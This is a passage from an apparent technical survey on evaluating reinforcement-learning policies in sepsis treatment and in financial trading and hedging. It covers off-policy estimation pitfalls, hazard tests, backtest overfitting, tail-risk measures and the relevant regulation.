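Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods by training a sepsis policy on 80% of their patients and evaluating it on the other 20%, with 50 random splits. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in each test set had records that matched the learned policy throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the evaluation depended on a few people who left intensive care, or died there, unusually soon. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

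The estimates were correspondingly poor. Ordinary importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. By a weighted doubly robust estimate, the learned policy seemed to do better than the clinicians, but that estimate was biased upward because it relied on a model that overestimated values. With a weighted estimate that used no model, the advantage disappeared, and the policy that appeared best was to give no patient any fluids or vasopressors.

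That result came from selection, because the only records that match a never-treat policy belong to patients who received neither treatment, and most of them were less ill to begin with. A similar problem can arise in training. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many died. The algorithm therefore learned that the usual treatment led to bad outcomes, but had too few untreated cases to learn that withholding it would be worse. A policy can withhold treatment from the sickest patients and still score well, because the same gap in the records affects both its training and its evaluation.

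Another common check was just as misleading. Some researchers plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which seemed to favour the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and both produced the same U-shaped curve. For the never-treat policy, the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses.

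The learned policy also depended on small technical choices. To simplify the data, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups with an algorithm that starts from a random arrangement. When they repeated this from new random starts, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III. Best Practice AI's *Researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions* reports that mortality in a large validation group was lower when doctors' doses matched the system's recommendations. Random and never-treat policies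 can also pass this kind of comparison. Three of the AI Clinician's authors co-wrote Gottesman and colleagues' warning about such comparisons.

The 2018 study also used weighted importance sampling. Riachi and colleagues report that it trained policies on 500 groupings of the patients and chose the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. The highest of 500 bounds is likely to be too high, as with the best of many seeds. Validation on a second database helps with this, but it can't supply reasons for treatment that are missing from the records.

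Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In their reconstruction, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' policy in most repetitions. As summarized in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), they argued that common treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low estimated values, while rare treatments have noisy estimates that can be high by chance. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest estimate may therefore recommend a dangerous one. They also objected that four-hour steps are too coarse for patients whose blood pressure can collapse in minutes.

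In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They agreed that the no-drug policy scores well only because the patients whose treatment matched it were the healthiest, but argued that the AI Clinician does not share this bias because it recommends more vasopressors on average than clinicians give.

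This answers the criticism that the AI Clinician is effectively a no-drug policy, but it does not show that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations are typical. In a similar experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the patients whose treatment matched the learned policy were far from typical.

The reply adds that clinicians chose the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the model's 750 patient states. Clinicians had therefore tried the recommended treatments in those states, but at 5% agreement, only one record in 8,000 would match the policy on three consecutive decisions. The reply also reports that simulating the clinicians' own policy in the model gave a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the true 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces ordinary care, but it is little evidence of how patients would respond to a policy that departs from it.

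Later work has paid more attention to the number of usable records, measured by the effective sample size. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained policies with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays. Survival scored 100 and death 0, so the clinicians' value was their patients' survival rate, 94.1%. In validation, policies with a small effective sample size had estimated values close to 100, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size rose. In the final test, one policy had an estimated value of 96.9 and an effective sample size of 2.2. The policy with the largest effective sample size, 431, had an estimated value of 94.1, the same as the clinicians' value.

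Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value would therefore favour policies with the least evidence. Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size before comparing values, but they had to set the minimum by hand. The shorter time steps that Jeter and colleagues had wanted make the minimum harder to meet, because they add decisions where the policy and clinicians can differ.

### A test against four hazards

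An evaluator can also check a policy's decisions without estimating how patients would have fared. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include some of the AI Clinician's creators, defined four decisions that clinical experts consider hazardous. They checked 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III for these decisions.

| Hazard | Decision points where it could arise | Share where clinicians did it |
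|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: the maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluids | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: the maximum dose of fluids | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Overall, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, or 2.2% of all decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 at the same points, 6.6% fewer. It did better than clinicians on three hazards, but the difference on the hazard listed third in the table was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The retrained version would have made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 1.9% of all decisions.

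The test is useful because it is easy to see what it measures, and it does not depend on a handful of matching records. But the improvement is modest, and Festor and colleagues measured it on the training data. They also tested the policy only in situations that resulted from clinicians' decisions. If the policy chose every treatment during a patient's stay, other situations would arise, in which it might make more or fewer hazardous decisions.

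Some of the clinicians' hazardous decisions were probably deliberate. The data included some dying patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat their low blood pressure, and patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need unusually high blood pressure. Making fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians therefore does not prove that a policy provides better care.

Festor and colleagues also report off-policy estimates of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. If the scale still runs from −100 for certain death to 100 for certain survival, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost no sepsis patients die. The hazard counts are much more believable than these estimates.

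### From records to patients

In September 2026, Zhao proposed a six-step "evidence ladder" in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Each step depends on the earlier steps and does not replace them.

| Step | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Clinicians' review of the states, treatments and rewards |
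| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for untried treatments, missing data and unrecorded reasons |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with uncertainty and simple alternatives |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, other hospitals, different rewards, worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Silent trials, randomized trials, controlled release |
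| Lifecycle | Does it keep helping? | Monitoring, re-evaluation, a way to withdraw it |

Errors at the first step can look like medical discoveries. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy whose only possible treatment was to put patients on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The policy had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment available to it. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess ventilation disappeared.

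Zhao's advice on rewards also applies to the AI Clinician's retraining. A large enough expected gain can outweigh the penalty for a hazardous decision, so Zhao recommends hard limits for treatments that clinicians would never allow. Zhao also asks researchers to report at least two kinds of off-policy estimate, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions with too little data. If the estimates disagree, Zhao asks researchers to report the disagreement as a result instead of choosing the most favourable estimate.

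Stress tests need enough severe cases to be informative. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a language model on simulated cases in which it had to ask for findings and then choose an action. When rewarded only for the final decision, the model often scored higher on average but asked fewer questions and failed on rare emergencies. Their main diagnosis test contained only two high-risk cases, enough to reveal a failure but far too few to measure how often it happens.

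Tang and Wiens suggest an extra step between testing a policy on past records and trying it on patients, in which clinicians predict what would have happened under treatments that weren't given. Simply adding these predictions to the data would count some patients twice, which in their example raises an estimate from the correct 0.5 to 0.67. They avoid this by splitting each patient's weight between the real outcome and the predictions. The method worked well in simulations, but in practice it would depend on how accurately clinicians can predict the effects of treatments they chose not to give.

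The next step is a silent trial, in which the policy makes recommendations on live data but the treating clinicians don't see them. This can reveal missing measurements, late results and hazardous suggestions without risk to patients. It can't show whether patients would do better under the policy, because clinicians still make every decision.

Once clinicians see an algorithm's recommendations, the policy being tested depends on both the clinicians and the algorithm. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for patients described on a computer. Seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion changed their fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres per hour. Adding a simple explanation made no substantial difference, and doctors who said they found the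 explanations useful did not follow the advice more closely. When a suggestion was higher than doctors' usual dose, their choices varied more. An off-policy estimate that assumes doctors always follow the recommendations would not describe how these doctors prescribed.

Only a trial with real patients can show a treatment policy's effect on their health, and the trial may need to be large. Suppose ordinary care has a mortality of 22% and a policy reduces it to 20%. A randomized trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can't identify the policy's mistakes from deaths alone, since many patients die under any treatment. A trial should also count specific harms, such as dangerous overdoses. If none of the 6,500 patients on the policy suffered a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about one in 2,200.

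Zhao finds that such evidence is scarce and that most work on treatment still develops policies from past records. An exception in the survey is a 2014 study in which reinforcement learning controlled the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers. Trials are easier for health apps, where a bad decision usually does little damage. Oralytics, a programme that encourages toothbrushing, used reinforcement learning in a registered clinical trial to decide when to send prompts, and the algorithm kept learning during the trial. These trials tend to measure short-term changes in behaviour, and Zhao notes that lasting health benefits are a separate question.

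### Approval of systems that change

Medical regulators have traditionally approved a fixed product, but developers may want to retrain a policy as patients and practice change. In the United States, a manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration finalized in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn similarly needs no new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered.

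A useful plan for a dosing policy would specify the hazard tests, the number of cases in each severity group and the results that would block a release. It would also have to account for the policy's effect on later data. Once doctors start to follow the recommendations, new records contain fewer examples of other treatments, so the next version will have less evidence about them. Zhao therefore recommends monitoring patients' outcomes and how often clinicians override the policy, and deciding beforehand what would trigger a review or a return to the previous version.

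## Finance: backtests, losses and changing markets

A trading firm can test a policy on past records more easily than a hospital can. Nobody knows how a patient would have responded to a different dose, but a share price would have been almost the same if a small investor had bought ten more shares. The firm can therefore run a backtest, which means replaying old prices, letting the policy trade and adding up the gains and losses. A backtest needs no importance weights and is easy to repeat, so firms can run thousands and pick the policy that performs best.

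### What trading policies do and how they fail

The four uses of reinforcement learning in trading mentioned earlier can each fail badly in a different way.

| Task | What the policy decides | What a bad failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Order execution | How to split a large order into smaller ones | The price runs away before the order is complete, or the policy's own trades push it away |
| Hedging | What to hold against a position, such as an option the bank has sold | A sudden price move leaves the position uncovered |
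| Market making | The prices at which to offer to buy and to sell | Better-informed traders sell to the policy just before a fall |
| Portfolio choice | How to divide money among assets | Assets that used to move separately fall together |

Speed makes all of these problems worse. In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital released faulty order-routing software, which did not use reinforcement learning. The software made more than four million unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A firm should therefore test its order limits and off switch as carefully as it tests the policy.

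### How losses compound

A fund that loses a fraction l of its capital needs a gain of l/(1 − l) to recover, which is 11% after a 10% loss, 100% after a 50% loss and 900% after a 90% loss.

Borrowing magnifies this. A fund with 100 of its own money and 300 of borrowed money holds assets worth 400. If those assets fall by 10%, the fund loses 40% of its own money and needs a 67% gain on what remains to recover. If they fall by 25%, it loses all of its own money.

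Compounding also affects the choice of reward. If the reward is each day's percentage change, a gain of 50% and a loss of 50% add up to zero, so training does not penalize the pair even though it turns 100 into 75. If the reward is the logarithm of each day's growth factor, the two days add up to ln 1.5 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.75, which correctly reflects the 25% loss.

### What a backtest leaves out

The most basic fault of backtests is that there is only one history to test on. Ten years of daily prices contain about 2,500 days but perhaps only one or two crises, and the years from 2010 to 2019 contain nothing like 2008. If a policy earns a little on most days but has a one in 1,000 chance each day of a ruinous loss, a one-year backtest has a 78% chance of showing no such loss.

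Information can also leak from the future into the test. A developer who rescales prices using the average of the whole period gives the policy information about later prices. Choosing from the companies in today's stock index has a similar effect, because it leaves out those that failed. If 90 of 100 companies gain 10% and the other ten go bankrupt, the average return is −1%, but a backtest on the survivors shows 10%. Testing a language model on 2024 prices can also leak information if the model was trained on text from 2025, because that text may describe what happened to those prices.

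Trading costs can turn a profit into a loss. A policy that gains 0.04% a day before costs makes about 10% a year. If it trades half its portfolio every day and pays 0.1% of the amount traded, the costs come to 12.5% a year.

Finally, recorded prices do not react to the policy's trades. Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, models the price that a policy actually pays as

m + (s/2) sgn(u) + ηu + Σⱼ G(j)uₜ₋ⱼ.

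Here m is the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, s is the gap between them, and u is the size of the trade, which is negative for a sale. The term ηu is the trade's immediate effect on the price, and the last term is the remaining effect of recent trades. A simple backtest includes only m, or only m and s.

Suppose a policy's expected gain is 10 cents a share, but every 1,000 shares it buys raise the share price by one cent. A backtest that ignores this effect shows a profit of $1,000 on 10,000 shares, when the true profit is zero. The most profitable order is 5,000 shares, which earns $250.

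Researchers have tried to model how markets react to a policy's trades. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) uses a simulated market in which new orders depend on the orders already waiting, so a policy's trades affect later orders. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) trains policies against the worst of a range of possible price reactions. Both approaches still need real trades to test whether the assumed reactions are realistic.

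### The best of many backtests

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return, usually measured in excess of a safe asset's return, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. With T years of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio near zero is about 1/√T. With one year, it is about 1, so a strategy with a true ratio of zero has about a 16% chance of showing a ratio of 1 or more. An observed ratio of 0.5 would need about 11 years of data to be significantly above zero.

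That assumes the firm tried only one strategy. The table shows the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of several independent strategies when none has real value.

| Strategies tried | One year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio to correct for this. It starts with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would show,

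SR₀ = v[0.423 z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 z(1 − 1/(eN))],

where v is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the N strategies, z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, and e is about 2.718. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, n is the number of returns, and g₃ and g₄ are their skewness and kurtosis. Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, so with daily data an annual ratio has to be divided by about 16. The result is a probability, and a common requirement is that it exceed 95%.

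A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 over 250 days of normally distributed returns has a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 99.8% if it was the only one tried. If it was the best of 100 strategies whose annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1, the benchmark SR₀ is 2.5 and the DSR falls to 68%.

In reinforcement learning, N includes every policy whose backtest could have influenced the choice. A developer who tries 20 settings with five seeds each has 100 trials, and choosing among ten checkpoints from each run raises the total to 1,000. These trials are not independent, because policies trained on the same data often make similar trades. If 100 worthless policies had returns with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the best one-year Sharpe ratio would average about 1.8 instead of 2.5. The formula accounts for part of this, because similar policies have similar Sharpe ratios, which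 makes v smaller.

But v measures only the differences between policies, so it misses any luck they share. If policies trained from 100 seeds all learn to buy technology shares, and technology shares happen to do well, all 100 look good. Their agreement shows that training is consistent, but the evidence about the market still comes from one history. The skewness and kurtosis terms are similarly limited, because they reflect only losses that occurred in the data.

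Bailey, López de Prado and two colleagues also proposed the probability of backtest overfitting. It measures how often choosing the best performer in one part of the data leads to a poor choice in the rest:

1. Divide the return records of all N strategies into an even number of time blocks, such as 16.
2. Choose eight blocks and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in them.
3. Rank that strategy against the others in the remaining eight blocks.
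4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen strategy falls in the bottom half. A figure near 50% means the selection is no better than picking at random.

This method overstates performance if the policies were trained on the whole history, because that history includes the test blocks. The developer can either apply the method only to data kept out of training or retrain the policies for every split, which would usually take far too much computing. Reserving one final period for testing is simpler, but a single year is a weak test because a policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 16% chance of losing money in any given year.

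### From backtests to later results

In 2016 Thomas Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 trading algorithms written by members of the public on the platform Quantopian. They compared each algorithm's backtest with its results on market data from after it was written. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and maximum drawdown in the backtest were more informative. The gap between the backtest and the later result tended to be larger when the algorithm's author had run more backtests, as expected if people select the best of many backtests.

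Returns from published strategies also decline. In another 2016 study, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published predictors of share returns. The average return was 26% lower in the years after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. The 26% decline is a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. The extra decline after publication probably came from investors who read the research and traded on it.

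Neither study was about reinforcement learning, and both used historical prices instead of actual trades. Public contests with real money provide more direct evidence, but they tend to be short. In Alpha Arena, in autumn 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 for about two and a half weeks. The best gained about 22% and the worst lost more than 60%. After such a short period, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 4.6, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill. Each model also had only one account, so the variation between runs is unknown.

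Trading firms have far better evidence but publish very little of it. JPMorgan and Royal Bank of Canada have announced execution systems that use reinforcement learning, but their public descriptions emphasize better average prices, not the worst days or the differences between training runs. Firms have good reason to keep details secret, because rivals could copy a successful policy or trade against it. But firms are also more likely to publicize a success than a policy they switched off, so the public record probably makes these systems look better than they are.

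### Hedging agents trained on tail losses

Hedging is one of the clearest uses for a tail measure, because its purpose is to avoid large losses. Suppose a bank sells a call option for 2.3, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at 100 in a month. If the share rises to 120, the bank pays out 20 and loses 17.7. If it had also bought half a share at 100, it would have gained 10 on that and lost only 7.7. In practice, the bank adjusts its holding as the price moves, and each adjustment costs money.

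*Deep Hedging*, by Hans Buehler, Lukas Gonon, Josef Teichmann and Ben Wood (2018), trained neural networks to choose these adjustments. The loss on one simulated price path is

L = Z − p − Σ hₜ(Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) + costs,

where Z is the payout on the option, p is the price the bank received, hₜ is the number of shares it holds and Sₜ is the share price. The network can learn to minimize the CVaR of L by using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula,

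CVaR_α(L) = min over w of {w + E[max(L − w, 0)]/α}.

The best w is the VaR, so the expression adds the average excess over the VaR to the VaR. Training adjusts w and the network together. In a simulated market without trading costs, the networks came close to the theoretical hedge. The method can also handle trading costs, for which exact theoretical solutions are rare.

Zhang trains a policy to hedge a position in American share options and in options on expected volatility, using a CVaR objective with hard limits on trading. The method uses IQN to predict the distribution of losses and PPO to improve the policy. The CVaR level α falls from 0.10 to 0.025 during training, so the policy increasingly concentrates on rarer losses.

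A separate safety layer checks every trade. It solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted trade closest to the one the policy proposed. The limits cover borrowing, the size and speed of trades, and the gap between actual and target exposure. If h is the room left before a limit, the layer requires

hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − κ)hₜ,

where κ is between 0 and 1. With a leverage limit of 4, current leverage of 3 and κ = 0.2, the next trade can raise leverage to at most 3.2. The layer also records which limit changed each trade, so that risk managers can see why the system overrode the policy.

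In simulation, the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes were better than with a baseline that used only the safety layer, and typical outcomes were about the same. Removing the CVaR objective left the hard limits intact but made the tail worse. These results are hard to assess because Zhang presents them mainly as charts and a table of arrows that show direction but not size. The samples may also be small. Zhang mentions 200 and 400 paths, and at α = 0.025, only five of 200 paths fall in the tail.

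Zhang reports no violations of the hard limits when the safety layer found a trade that satisfied all of them, which is close to true by definition. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the error in the layer's market model stays below a fixed bound, which it may not do in a crash. The fund described earlier, with assets of 400 and 100 of its own money, has a leverage of 4. If prices fall 10% overnight, its assets fall to 360 and its own money to 60, so its leverage rises to 6 even though it hasn't traded.

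### When the real market differs from the simulated one

A hedging policy is prepared only for the market conditions it was trained on. The price of 2.3 in the option example is roughly right for a share with an annual volatility of 20%. If the volatility turns out to be 40%, the option was worth about 4.6, and the bank loses 2.3 per option on average. If the share price has no upward or downward trend, hedging can make the losses less variable but cannot remove the average loss.

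Price jumps are a different problem because the policy cannot trade partway through them. The share in the 20% example typically moves about 1.3% a day, so a policy that adjusts its hedge daily can keep up. But if a takeover bid raises the price by 20% overnight, the bank, hedged with half a share, loses about 7.7. A simulator in which prices move continuously will never produce this loss.

Zhang notes that the simulator lacks some features of real markets, including jumps in the share price. Zhang reports that the tail improvement persisted in tests outside the training range, which included different volatility, stronger links between shares and volatility, larger price reactions to trades, and options close to expiry. But these tests change the settings of one simulator, so they are much weaker evidence than tests on prices from a real crisis. Zhang suggests replaying historical data and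 feeding real returns into the simulator as next steps.

Relationships between assets change too. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, American government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, so a portfolio policy trained on those years could learn to use bonds as protection. In 2022, inflation and rising interest rates caused both to fall. American shares lost about 18% and a broad index of American bonds lost about 13%, so a portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds lost about 16%.

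Retraining a policy only on recent data, such as the past year, helps it adapt quickly but leaves very few bad days in its training data. A firm can test this trade-off with a walk-forward backtest, which trains on one period, tests on the next, and then moves both periods forward. This evaluates the retraining procedure rather than a single policy, but it still covers only one market history.

### Why tail forecasts are hard to check

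Banks and funds also forecast their own tail losses. Bank regulators use expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which is CVaR at α = 0.025. A year has about 250 trading days, so about six fall in this tail.

Six days give a very rough estimate. If daily losses are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the expected shortfall is about 9% of its value. With heavier tails, such as those of a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about 29%. Reducing that 29% to 10% would take about eight years of data, over which the market and the policy would probably both change. Bad days also tend to cluster, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

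Counting how often losses exceed the forecast VaR does not test the expected shortfall, so Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely proposed a separate test in 2014. If Lₜ is the loss on day t, ESₜ the forecast and Iₜ is 1 when the loss exceeds the forecast VaR and 0 otherwise, the test calculates

Z = 1 − Σ LₜIₜ / (nα ESₜ).

Z averages zero when forecasts are correct and is negative when losses are larger than predicted. With 250 days of data and α = 0.025, the test rejects a forecast at the 5% level when Z is below about −0.7. Losses beyond the VaR must therefore total about 70% more than predicted before the test rejects the forecast as too low on one year of data.

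A developer can test a policy on a million simulated days and get a precise estimate of expected shortfall, but that estimate applies only to the simulator. Extreme value theory can make better use of the real data, though it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

### Bank capital rules

Banks have to hold capital, their own money, against possible trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the international standard for banks that use their own risk models. These banks must calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5% level every day, for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses the approach.

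Because recent markets may have been quiet, the standard requires banks to use the 12 months that would have caused their current portfolio the largest loss, searching back to at least 2007. It also sets longer periods for positions that are slow to sell. The basic calculation covers ten days, but the period is 20 days for the volatility of large companies' shares, 60 days for that of small companies' shares and 120 days for the volatility of credit spreads. If all of a position's risk has a 60-day period, its expected shortfall is √6, or about 2.4, times the ten-day figure.

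The Basel Committee bases banks' capital requirements on expected shortfall but uses VaR for the backtest. Banks must compare a one-day VaR at α = 0.01 with each day's result over the past 12 months. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Capital requirements rise with the number of exceptions.

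An accurate model would average about 2.5 exceptions a year and have an 11% chance of five or more. A model with twice the correct exception rate would still have a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee accepts that an accurate model can land in the amber zone but considers this more likely for an inaccurate one. Like VaR itself, the count does not measure how large the exceptions are.

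These rules measure the risk of a bank's positions, not of the policy that trades them. The VaR calculation assumes that positions stay fixed, and the Basel Committee chose a one-day backtest partly because large banks' portfolios change so much over longer periods. A policy could end every day with modest positions and still tend to sell into a falling market, which is dangerous. The backtest may help detect this, because it uses both the actual result and a hypothetical one that leaves out trading during the day. If actual losses are much larger than hypothetical ones on bad days, the policy's trades may be making them worse.

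As of early December 2026, these rules were still not fully in force in the major Western markets. They belong to a package called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book:

- **United States:** Regulators issued a new proposal in March 2026. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that it makes a standardized calculation the default and allows internal models only with approval, desk by desk. On December 1, as Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, expected a final vote by the end of the month.
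- **European Union:** The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* sets a start date of January 1, 2027, with three years of temporary relief, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The longer-term rules were still under discussion in December, according to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.
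- **United Kingdom:** The Council of the EU expects Britain to apply the standardized approach from 2027 and the rules for internal models from 2028.

Internal models may remain uncommon even then. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect the reforms to increase their use only slightly. If a bank uses the standardized approach, regulators' formulas determine its capital requirement, so a better estimate of its own tail risk would not change it.

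### Guidance on model risk

Supervisors also expect banks to manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other American agencies on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance recommends testing models on data from outside the development sample and from other periods, comparing their output with real outcomes, and monitoring them as markets and products change. Validation should normally come before first use, and independent experts should have enough authority in the bank to force changes. The guidance also recommends that banks consider models together, because several can fail at once if they rely on the same data or assumptions. Ten trading policies trained on the same price history, for example, may not provide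 much diversification.

The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

It is also unclear how far the guidance covers reinforcement learning. It applies to conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as new and rapidly evolving. A small network that adjusts a hedge is not generative, but it might count as agentic because it chooses actions on its own. It may also fall outside the guidance's definition of a model, which is something that produces quantitative estimates. A cautious bank would apply the same principles anyway. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

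Rules on automated trading govern a policy's actions more directly. The European Union requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. In the United States, brokers with market access must have automatic checks that block orders above preset limits. Regulators enforced this rule against Knight Capital after its 2012 losses.
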